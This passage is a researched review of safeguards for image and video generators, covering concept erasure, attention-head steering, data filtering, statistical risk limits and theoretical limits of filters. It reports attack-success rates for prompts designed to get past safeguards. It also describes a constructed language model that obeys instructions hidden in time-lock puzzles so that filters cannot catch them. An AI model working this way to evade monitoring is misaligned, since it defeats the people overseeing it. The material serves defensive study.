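Most of the other methods suppressed the pair by damaging the model's ability to produce either the object or the style. SalUn mainly lost the style, FMN mainly lost the object, and ESD lost much of both. CoGFD largely preserved both. But the researchers kept training each model until classifiers found neither the object nor the style in pictures for the erased pair. A user who asked for a sketch of a cat would therefore get neither a sketch nor a cat, though a cat in another style might have been a better response.

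Because the prompts in these tests state the combination that the operator wants to prevent, they test compositional harm well but are a weaker test of content that the prompt doesn't name. To stop "videogame, plumber" from producing Mario, CoGFD's graph would have to contain that pair of words. The language model that builds the graph may miss such links, just as a prompt classifier can.

### What else disappears

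Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on a larger scale in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "an image of a small red wooden car". They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four pictures per prompt.

Erasing "car" should also remove red cars and small cars but leave buses alone. For prompts that should stop working, about 93% of pictures showed the target before erasure, and 23% to 34% still did afterwards, depending on the method. For prompts that should have been unaffected, the share of correct pictures fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Of the methods tested, UCE kept the highest share of these pictures correct (67%), but the target still appeared in 30% of the pictures it should have been erased from. RECE reduced that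 figure the most, to 23%, but only 58% of the pictures that should have been unaffected were correct.

The methods therefore missed some variants of the erased concept and also damaged harmless concepts. Variants further from the erased concept were more likely to remain, so the models could still draw a red bird after "bird" was erased. The damage to harmless concepts was greatest when they were close to the erased one. For example, models could no longer draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

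Erasing a general category hardly affected its members. In seven of the eleven categories tested, including vehicles, animals and food, prompts naming specific members still produced the category more than 80% of the time with every erasure method. For vehicles, the rate was 96% before erasure and 92% to 95% after. Keyword filters have the same weakness, since one that blocks "vehicle" still lets "car" through.

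Erasure can also disturb how a model combines the rest of a scene. If a prompt asks for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased may draw a wooden bird. The researchers tested prompts that gave an attribute to the erased object and also mentioned another object. The other object took on the attribute in 35% of cases before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards. Maps of the connections between words and picture showed "wooden" shifting from the bench to the bird.

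Erasing more variants of a concept does not necessarily stop a model from drawing it. When Saha and colleagues erased all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better, though with some methods the models still drew couch-like objects.

Common quality scores can miss these effects. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ESD lowered the score for how well pictures matched ordinary captions only from 30.9 to 30.6. Those captions cover a wide range of everyday scenes, and Li and colleagues point out that most have little to do with the erased concept. An operator who erases storms should test rain, waves and grey skies, as well as a random sample of everything else.

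### Intervening while the picture takes shape

An alternative is to leave the weights alone and correct the generator as it works. Huang and colleagues' method, AEGIS, does this for associated prompts. They first compared three kinds of prompt, which correspond to "a storm at sea" (explicit), "an old lighthouse in November" (associated) and "an old lighthouse in June" (benign). The associated prompt has to be closer in the text encoder to the benign one than to the explicit one:

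cos(E(associated), E(benign)) − cos(E(associated), E(explicit)) ≥ δ

where E is the encoding and δ a chosen margin. The finished picture nevertheless has to look more like the explicit one.

To find out when this happens, the researchers also ran the generator on a fixed reference prompt that explicitly named the forbidden content. At each denoising step, they compared the generator's internal state for this prompt with its state for the prompt under test. They rescaled the similarity so that benign prompts scored 0 and explicit ones scored 1. Associated prompts began close to 0 and moved towards 1 during the middle steps.

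This seems to conflict with CoGFD, which works best on the earliest steps, but the two methods may concern different features. Combinations depend on which objects appear and where, while many associated prompts in Huang and colleagues' tests rely on similar colours and textures, which can emerge later.

The researchers next looked for where in the network the change occurs. A diffusion model contains many attention heads, units that pass information from the prompt to the picture or between parts of the picture. For each forbidden concept, the researchers used 60 associated and 60 benign prompts to fit a regression that kept only the most informative heads. About 10% of the heads accounted for almost 70% of the signal.

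AEGIS changes only those heads. If v is a head's output and a is its output for the reference prompt, the software replaces v with

v − α ω ‖v‖ a/‖a‖, where ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, a)/β))

The factor ω is a gate that is zero when v has no similarity to the reference and reaches 1 when the similarity reaches β. Because Huang and colleagues set β to 0.01, the gate is almost an on/off switch, though they present it as a gradual control. The push is also strong, with α at 4.5 for violence and 6 for sexual content. In a two-dimensional example with the reference at (1, 0) and α = 4.5, an output of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−3.9, 0.8). Removing only the shared part, as ConceptGuard does with encoded words, would give (0, 0.8). When the researchers weakened the gate so that AEGIS came closer to removing only the shared part, some forbidden content remained.

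The table shows how often associated prompts produced forbidden content before and after the intervention. The researchers identified the relevant heads separately for each generator.

| Generator | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98% → 3% | 65% → 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 54% → 2% | 51% → 4% |
| FLUX.1 | 85% → 40% | 58% → 26% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS had attack success rates of 3% for sexual content and 0% for violence, lower than every competing method tested on each concept (16 in total). The best competing rates were 11% for sexual content and 5% for violence. Because the violence test used only 121 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. AEGIS also kept the rates for explicit and adversarial prompts between 1% and 9%. But FLUX.1, which has a newer design, still produced forbidden content for a quarter to two fifths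 of the associated prompts.

AEGIS had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had used prompts of the same kind to choose its heads. When they retrained ESD with such prompts, its rates for the two concepts fell from 80% and 30% to zero. Another method, AdvUnlearn, reached 0% and 7%. Much of AEGIS's lead in safety therefore came from its examples rather than its method. AEGIS still did somewhat less damage. The version that suppresses sexual content had a caption match of 30.2, compared with 29.6 for the retrained ESD and 30.9 for the unmodified model.

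The measure of sexual content was also broad. Its detector counted exposed feet, bellies and armpits, which made up just over half of all detections for associated prompts on the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. A picture of someone in a swimsuit could count as sexual content, so the starting rate of 98% probably exaggerates the problem.

When the researchers applied the same push to randomly chosen heads, forbidden content almost disappeared, but so did recognisable pictures.

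For an operator, the most important question may be whether AEGIS spares harmless pictures that resemble the ones it suppresses, such as someone chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin. Huang and colleagues tested this with only five prompts per concept. AEGIS scored 35.3 and 34.8 for how well the pictures matched these prompts, compared with 33.1 and 33.3 for the unmodified model. Suppressing violence is unlikely to make a generator better at drawing harmless scenes, so the differences are probably due mostly to the small sample. Even if all five pictures for a concept had been perfect, a method that spoiled 45% of such pictures would have had a 5% chance of producing the same result.

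AEGIS has a clear advantage over a list of cues because the operator doesn't have to predict every prompt that could lead to a forbidden picture. The operator does have to specify what the generator must not draw and supply some examples. AEGIS adds less than a second to the three seconds that Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes to generate a picture.

### Pulling video generation back to normal

In *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to video. They compared 128 prompts designed to produce forbidden videos with 128 harmless ones. The two groups differed most in the deeper of the layers that connect text with video. These differences grew with each denoising step, so a prompt's effect became easier to recognise during generation, as with AEGIS.

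AEGIS pushes the model away from a particular concept, whereas SafeCA pulls it back towards its typical activity for harmless prompts. SafeCA records that activity and weakens the influence of words whose activity goes beyond the usual range, so the operator doesn't need a separate reference prompt for each forbidden subject. However, the correction can also affect harmless prompts. If the threshold is set at their 85th percentile, an example the researchers give, about 15% of harmless prompts would exceed it at any given point in the network. The correction is gradual, so it need not ruin their videos, but it may reduce quality more for unusual requests than for ordinary ones.

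On one set of 280 prompts designed to get around safeguards, SafeCA reduced the rate of forbidden videos from 54.3% to 23.9%. A keyword filter reduced it to 45.4%, and T2VShield, the best of the other defences, to 29.7%. The paper's summary reports an improvement of "about 20%", which is relative to T2VShield; the reduction relative to no defence is 56%. SafeCA added 0.1 seconds per video, compared with 17 seconds for T2VShield.

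SafeCA also changed harmless videos noticeably. Their frames scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical to the unprotected version. A video with different frames can still fit the prompt well, since another run of the same generator would also change the frames. But a separate measure of change in meaning rose from 0.018 with one component of SafeCA to 0.032 with all three, although the paper describes this as an improvement.

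Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCA may miss prompts whose meaning is implied in complex ways or develops over a long stretch of video. Association matters most in these cases. A direct test would use requests like those of Ying and colleagues, who compared naming forbidden content with implying it.

### Filtering the training data

An operator could also remove unwanted pictures from the training data. This is expensive for a finished model, which must be retrained. Zhu and colleagues report that retraining Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a filtered collection took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They add that heavy filtering has reduced picture quality and may still leave some unsafe content behind.

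Filtering reduces how often a subject appears more than it weakens the subject's associations. In the earlier collection of 1,000,000 examples, suppose that 5,000 pictures show a storm, 2,000 show a lighthouse and 200 show both. A filter that catches 95% of the storms leaves 250, including 10 with a lighthouse. The share of lighthouse pictures with a storm falls from 10% to 0.6%, which is a large gain in safety. But storms are now about 22 times as common in lighthouse pictures as in the filtered collection as a whole, compared with 20 times before filtering, so the PMI rises slightly. "Lighthouse" remains a strong cue for the few storms that the generator can still learn from.

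The filter also has to examine the images. If it checks only captions, it keeps images that show storms but have captions that don't mention them, and those are the images that train a generator to add storms when the prompt doesn't call for them.

Huang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how well filtering training data works. Without added protection, associated prompts produced sexual content 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 54% of the time on version 2.1, which was trained on filtered data. For violence, the rates were 65% and 51%. The two versions also differ in other ways, so filtering may explain only part of the drop.

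An operator could instead remove only the 200 pictures that show a lighthouse and a storm together, which are a tenth of the lighthouse pictures and 4% of the storm pictures. The generator could then no longer learn the association directly, but Wiedemer and colleagues' results for CLIP suggest that it could still combine the two. Nie and colleagues similarly point out that a generator that has unlearned Superman may still draw someone very like him from a description of a man in blue tights and a red cape.

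Filtering works best for things that an operator can do without. To prevent images that combine children and wine, the operator would have to remove all pictures of one or the other, and the generator would then do poorly at generating birthday parties or dinner tables.

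## Can a safety rule be stated over associations?

Detection, erasure and data filtering all need a rule that specifies what they should achieve. A rule such as "no storms" could apply to the words of a prompt, the prompt's meaning, what the generator is likely to draw or the picture the user receives. The table gives five possible versions of the rule.

| Rule | Best case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
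| Word rule: the prompt contains no listed word | Names with few spellings | Prompts can produce things they don't name |
| Reader rule: no reasonable reader would take the prompt as a request for forbidden content | Paraphrase and negation | A reader can't tell what the generator will add |
| Combination rule: the prompt contains no listed combination of concepts | A few combinations already known to cause harm | There are too many combinations to list |
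| Risk limit: the probability of forbidden output, given the prompt, is below ε | One generator and a small set of prompts | Small probabilities take many samples to measure |
| Output rule: the user receives no forbidden output, whatever the prompt | Content that people recognise on sight | Classifiers make mistakes, and some harm depends on context |

Only the risk limit and the output rule refer to what the generator produces, so only they cover learned associations directly.

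### Rules about the prompt

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern patterns in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A rule that bans particular words is syntactic, so software can check exactly whether a prompt complies.

A syntactic rule can guarantee safety if it lists what is allowed rather than what is forbidden. A greeting-card service could offer 500 fixed prompts, generate the pictures in advance and have people review them all. But users could then ask for nothing else, and Glukhov and colleagues compare a model restricted this way to a large lookup table.

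The reader rule handles paraphrase and negation, but it fails for the prompt "a lighthouse" because the generator adds a storm that the user didn't request. An operator could amend the rule to refer to a reader who knows the generator well. That reader would need to know how often the generator adds storms to lighthouses, so the amended rule would be a risk limit.

The combination rule, which seems the most direct way to write a rule over associations, would require reviewing too many combinations. The 21,718 words in Qu and Xie's list form 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each combination and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 330 years for the pairs and 2.4 million years for the triples. Leaving out words that have no association of their own would shorten the list but miss cases such as red and green, which suggested Christmas only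 together.

Software could score the pairs automatically, but a long list would also reject many harmless prompts. A prompt with ten concepts contains 45 pairs. If 1% of all pairs were on the list and prompts contained them at random, 36% of ten-concept prompts would contain at least one listed pair.

The rule is more practical when the operator lists harmful results instead of the cues that lead to them. The single entry "children drinking wine" covers all the prompts that might produce such a picture, which are too many to list. A short list of results can guide combination erasure or an output classifier. If it is used to check prompts, however, it misses those that lead to a harmful result without naming it, just as a word list does.

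### Putting a limit on the risk

A risk limit covers associations without anyone having to explain them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the risk as p, the probability that a judge labels a language model's randomly sampled response to a fixed prompt harmful. The judge can be a word list, a classifier or a person. There are far too many possible responses to calculate p exactly, but repeated sampling can put bounds on it.

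Suppose an operator wants to show that p is below ε and generates n pictures, none of them forbidden. If p were ε or more, the chance of such a clean result would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The times below assume three seconds per picture, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

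| Limit on the risk | Clean pictures needed | Time for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 3.5 months |

Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction and needs about 3,700 clean samples for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

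A prompt can satisfy the limit and still fail the test. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the prompt's true risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance that all 3,000 pictures are clean is only 74%. The operator could allow one or two forbidden pictures, but would then have to generate more pictures.

The judge also makes mistakes, which matter more when the limit is low. In *InGuard* (2026), a vision-language model flagged 22% to 94% of the pictures from risky prompts, depending on the category and the generator, and at most 3.2% of those from any category of benign prompts. A limit of 10% would separate these groups on average, though individual prompts may differ. A limit of 0.1% is much harder to apply. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, a prompt that produced 3,000 harmless pictures would get about 30 flags, and people would have to check them.

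Forbidden pictures that the judge misses weaken the guarantee. If the judge catches 87% of them, a bound of 1 flagged picture in 1,000 becomes a bound of 1.15 forbidden pictures in 1,000. This correction assumes that the misses are random. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of storm, even a million clean results are no evidence about how often that kind appears.

The result also holds only for one model with particular settings. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a language model's responses to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

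The computation needed grows with the number of prompts tested. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) used a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to certify a defence against altered prompts. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each prompt's bound had a separate confidence level of 99%. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 bounds was wrong could be as high as 39%.

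An operator who wants 95% confidence in a whole set of prompts therefore has to test each one more strictly. For the greeting-card service, a 0.01% chance of error per prompt would be enough, since 500 × 0.01% = 5%. Each prompt would then need about 9,200 clean pictures, or 4.6 million in all. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a similar correction when it certifies several configurations of a language model's safeguards at once.

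A service that accepts any prompt can't check every possible prompt against a risk limit, but it can estimate its average risk. If it generates one picture for each of 3,000 prompts sampled at random from real use and finds nothing forbidden, it has good evidence that the average is below 1 in 1,000. That average is useful for measuring the service, but it doesn't show that every prompt meets the limit, because one prompt in 2,000 could still produce forbidden content every time.

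The rule also has to specify whether ε applies to a picture or to a request. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports both the share of unsafe pictures and the share of prompts that led to at least one unsafe picture among ten. If the risk is 0.1% per picture, a request for ten pictures has about a 1% risk of producing at least one unsafe picture. OpenAI reports producing half a billion pictures a day. If every prompt were exactly at a limit of 0.1% per picture, a service of that size would produce 500,000 forbidden pictures a day.

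### Judging what the user receives

Under the output rule, the operator doesn't need to measure any associations, only how often the output classifier makes mistakes. If the classifier misses a share m of the forbidden pictures for a prompt c, the risk to the user is

P(forbidden picture delivered | c) = P(x ∈ F | c) × m

If a lighthouse prompt has a 10% chance of producing a storm and the classifier misses 13% of storms, the chance that a storm gets through is 1.3%. Taken literally, the output rule requires that chance to be zero, which would take a perfect classifier or a generator that never draws storms. In practice, an operator has to accept some small chance ε, so the rule becomes a risk limit for the generator and its safeguards together.

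*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI built a rule about outputs into the training of its language models. OpenAI's earlier models learned to answer fully or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. This approach was brittle. For example, the model o3 refused an openly suspicious request but answered a more neutral one for the same information.

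The newer method scores each response for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with

r = h × s

An unsafe answer has s = 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer that gives general information or suggests an alternative can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal, and this favors helping as far as the policy allows.

OpenAI tested this on two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. The safety gain is small, but the new method made the model more helpful without making it less safe, whereas simply loosening the refusal rule would have reduced safety.

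### Whether a prompt is risky and whether its author means harm

A historian reading an old court record, a nurse examining a patient and an abuser hiding an injury may all ask, in the same words, how long a bruise takes to fade. No classifier that receives only those words can tell the three people apart.

The risk of a prompt can also be at odds with the user's intent. Someone who innocently asks for a lighthouse may get a storm, and someone who wants a storm but words the request badly may get a calm sea. The risk P(x ∈ F | c) depends only on the prompt and the generator, so it is the same no matter who types the prompt.

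An operator can apply any of the five rules without knowing the user's intent, as long as the content is forbidden for everyone. The reader rule comes closest to requiring intent, but it concerns what the prompt requests, not what the user plans to do with the result. An operator can block a picture of a protected character without deciding whether the user wanted that character. But suspending the user's account treats the user as responsible, and a single prompt such as "videogame, plumber" is poor evidence of a plan to infringe copyright.

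Intent matters more when the same answer helps one person and lets another do harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says a model usually can't verify what users claim about themselves. It recommends imagining the same message from 1,000 users and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that the model should refuse even if only one user in a million would cause harm. Others are acceptable even if most people asking mean harm, because those people could do little damage or the benefit to everyone else is large.

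A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that a share q of the users mean harm, that an answer gives each of the others a benefit B and that it lets each harmful user do damage H. Answering does more good than harm if

(1 − q) B > q H

Answering a message does harm H if the user means harm and brings benefit B if the user doesn't. If one user in 1,000 means harm, answering is worthwhile as long as H is less than 999 times B. If 60% mean harm, H has to be less than two thirds of B. The only information about intent this rule needs is the share of people who might send the message that mean harm, which the operator can at least try to estimate.

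A user's stated purpose can still change whether a model should answer. Yuan and colleagues write that under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse a user who clearly expresses an intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed.

Models don't yet handle such differences consistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and counts a set as safe only if a model responds safely to all three. This is stricter than averaging over all responses. A model with 90% safe responses could have anywhere from 70% to 90% safe sets, depending on whether its failures fall in different sets or the same ones. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average scores, but GPT-5.4 had more safe sets.

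Their results also complicate OpenAI's approach. General answers to ambiguous requests were often still unsafe because they could reveal weak points or useful mechanisms even without giving steps. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered it in detail. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the responses and was also one of the models tested, so people should check the boundary between safe and unsafe general answers before an operator relies on this result.

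### Rules for the training data

A rule can also apply to the training data, before the model exists. The best-known example is a set of child safety commitments organised by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. Ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted them in April 2024, and an eleventh joined in July. Under the commitments, developers should remove abuse material from their training data (Thorn, 2024). They should also keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in that data, because some models can combine concepts they learned separately.

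This is a combination rule that applies to what the model learns rather than what the user types. It avoids the counting problem because it specifies one combination, chosen for the severity of the harm. It also covers prompts that nobody has thought of, regardless of the user's intent.

The commitments are still rather loose as a safety rule. They set no numerical limit, and Meta (2024) describes them as principles "to be applied as appropriate". A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that companies had filtered several training sets for abuse material, but that such filtering isn't enough because models can still learn harmful associations from legal material. It added that more companies need measures against this. Companies supplied some of the report's data, which Thorn did not verify.

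Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, tested what controlling the training data can achieve. They trained versions of the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, then generated 10,000 pictures with each version, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe content.

| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures generated |
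|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing every picture that the first classifier flagged reduced unsafe output from 20.6% to 16.6%. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged reduced it to 13.6%. The researchers found hardly any unsafe pictures left in that filtered collection, so missed pictures probably can't explain the remaining unsafe output. More likely, the model combined harmless things it had learned, which is the risk the child-safety commitments describe.

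The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures made 20.6% of the output unsafe in a collection of 8 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. A data rule should therefore limit the share of unsafe pictures, at least for collections of these sizes.

With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data. This suggests that unsafe training pictures mainly affect people who look for unsafe content. But there were only 1,000 ordinary prompts, so each version of the model produced only about ten unsafe pictures, and a small effect on ordinary users would be hard to detect.

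Later training can undo some of the benefit. When Friedrich and colleagues trained the cleanest model further on a small set of safe, real photographs, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. A rule that covers only the original training data would miss this increase.

The experiment tested removing unsafe pictures but did not test separating harmless ones. To test separation, researchers could train one generator on both elephants and bicycles, a second on elephants alone and a third on bicycles alone, then ask all three for an elephant on a bicycle. Comparing their pictures would show how much protection a model gains from never having learned one of the parts.

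### What theory proves about filters

Two theoretical papers argue that filtering has limits that better classifiers can't remove. Both are about language models and depend on assumptions that matter a great deal here.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. A filter that has to judge programs by what they do therefore can't always be right. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited, but Glukhov and colleagues cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

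Their second result assumes that the model can apply any reversible code to its output when a user asks, that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read, and that an encoded version of a forbidden output is also forbidden. Suppose a filter allows "calm sea" and forbids "storm". A user might have a code in which "calm sea" stands for "storm", so the filter has to forbid "calm sea" as well. The same argument applies to every other output, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

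The proof is sound, but the harm comes from a code that the user already knows. When a generator adds a storm to a picture of a lighthouse, anyone who looks at the picture can see the storm without knowing a code. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover filters that examine the prompt and the output together, and that they did not consider methods that use the model's internal calculations.

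Something close to compositional harm can also occur when a user collects several permitted answers in separate conversations and combines them into something forbidden. A filter that checks each answer alone can't prevent this. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so the danger varies from case to case.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base the main result of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* on time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Generating text involves many random choices, and those choices can encode a puzzle without making the text look unusual. They construct a language model that finds the puzzle in its prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much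 faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

A similar result holds for output filters, including filters with more computing power than the model. The proof uses a specially constructed model and standard of harm, under which an output is harmful if it contains a certain hidden puzzle. No efficient filter can then separate the harmful outputs from the harmless ones.

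These theorems show that filtering fails for some models, but not that it fails for every model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof is contrived. A learned association is very different from a hidden puzzle because it comes from co-occurrence in the training data, which researchers can count, and it affects the outputs, which they can sample. An operator who generates the picture before deciding whether to allow it also removes the speed advantage that the result on prompts depends on.

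Ball and colleagues concede that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result matters more when harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. Even a careful reader may not notice the harm in such an answer, and the output rule loses its main advantage.

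The papers rule out a guarantee that an external filter will work for any model and any user, however determined. Most operators don't need a guarantee that strong. Glukhov and colleagues write that the risks can be mitigated and recommend borrowing from computer security, where people have long worked with problems that have no complete solution.

Suppose a prompt produces a storm in 10% of pictures and an output classifier misses a tenth of those storms. A user who asks for four pictures then has a 4% chance of receiving a storm, instead of 34% without the classifier. A user who wants a 95% chance of getting one needs 299 pictures instead of 29. The classifier protects accidental users well but only slows down persistent ones, though 299 attempts are much easier to notice. Limits on repeated requests and monitoring of accounts, both common in computer security, can help here.

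An operator can also calculate an upper bound on the share of malicious prompts that a filter misses. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to do this for a language-model filter, using labelled examples that were not used to develop it. If the filter misses none of 300 malicious examples, its miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the malicious prompts the filter will face, so the bound may no longer hold once people change their wording to get past the filter.
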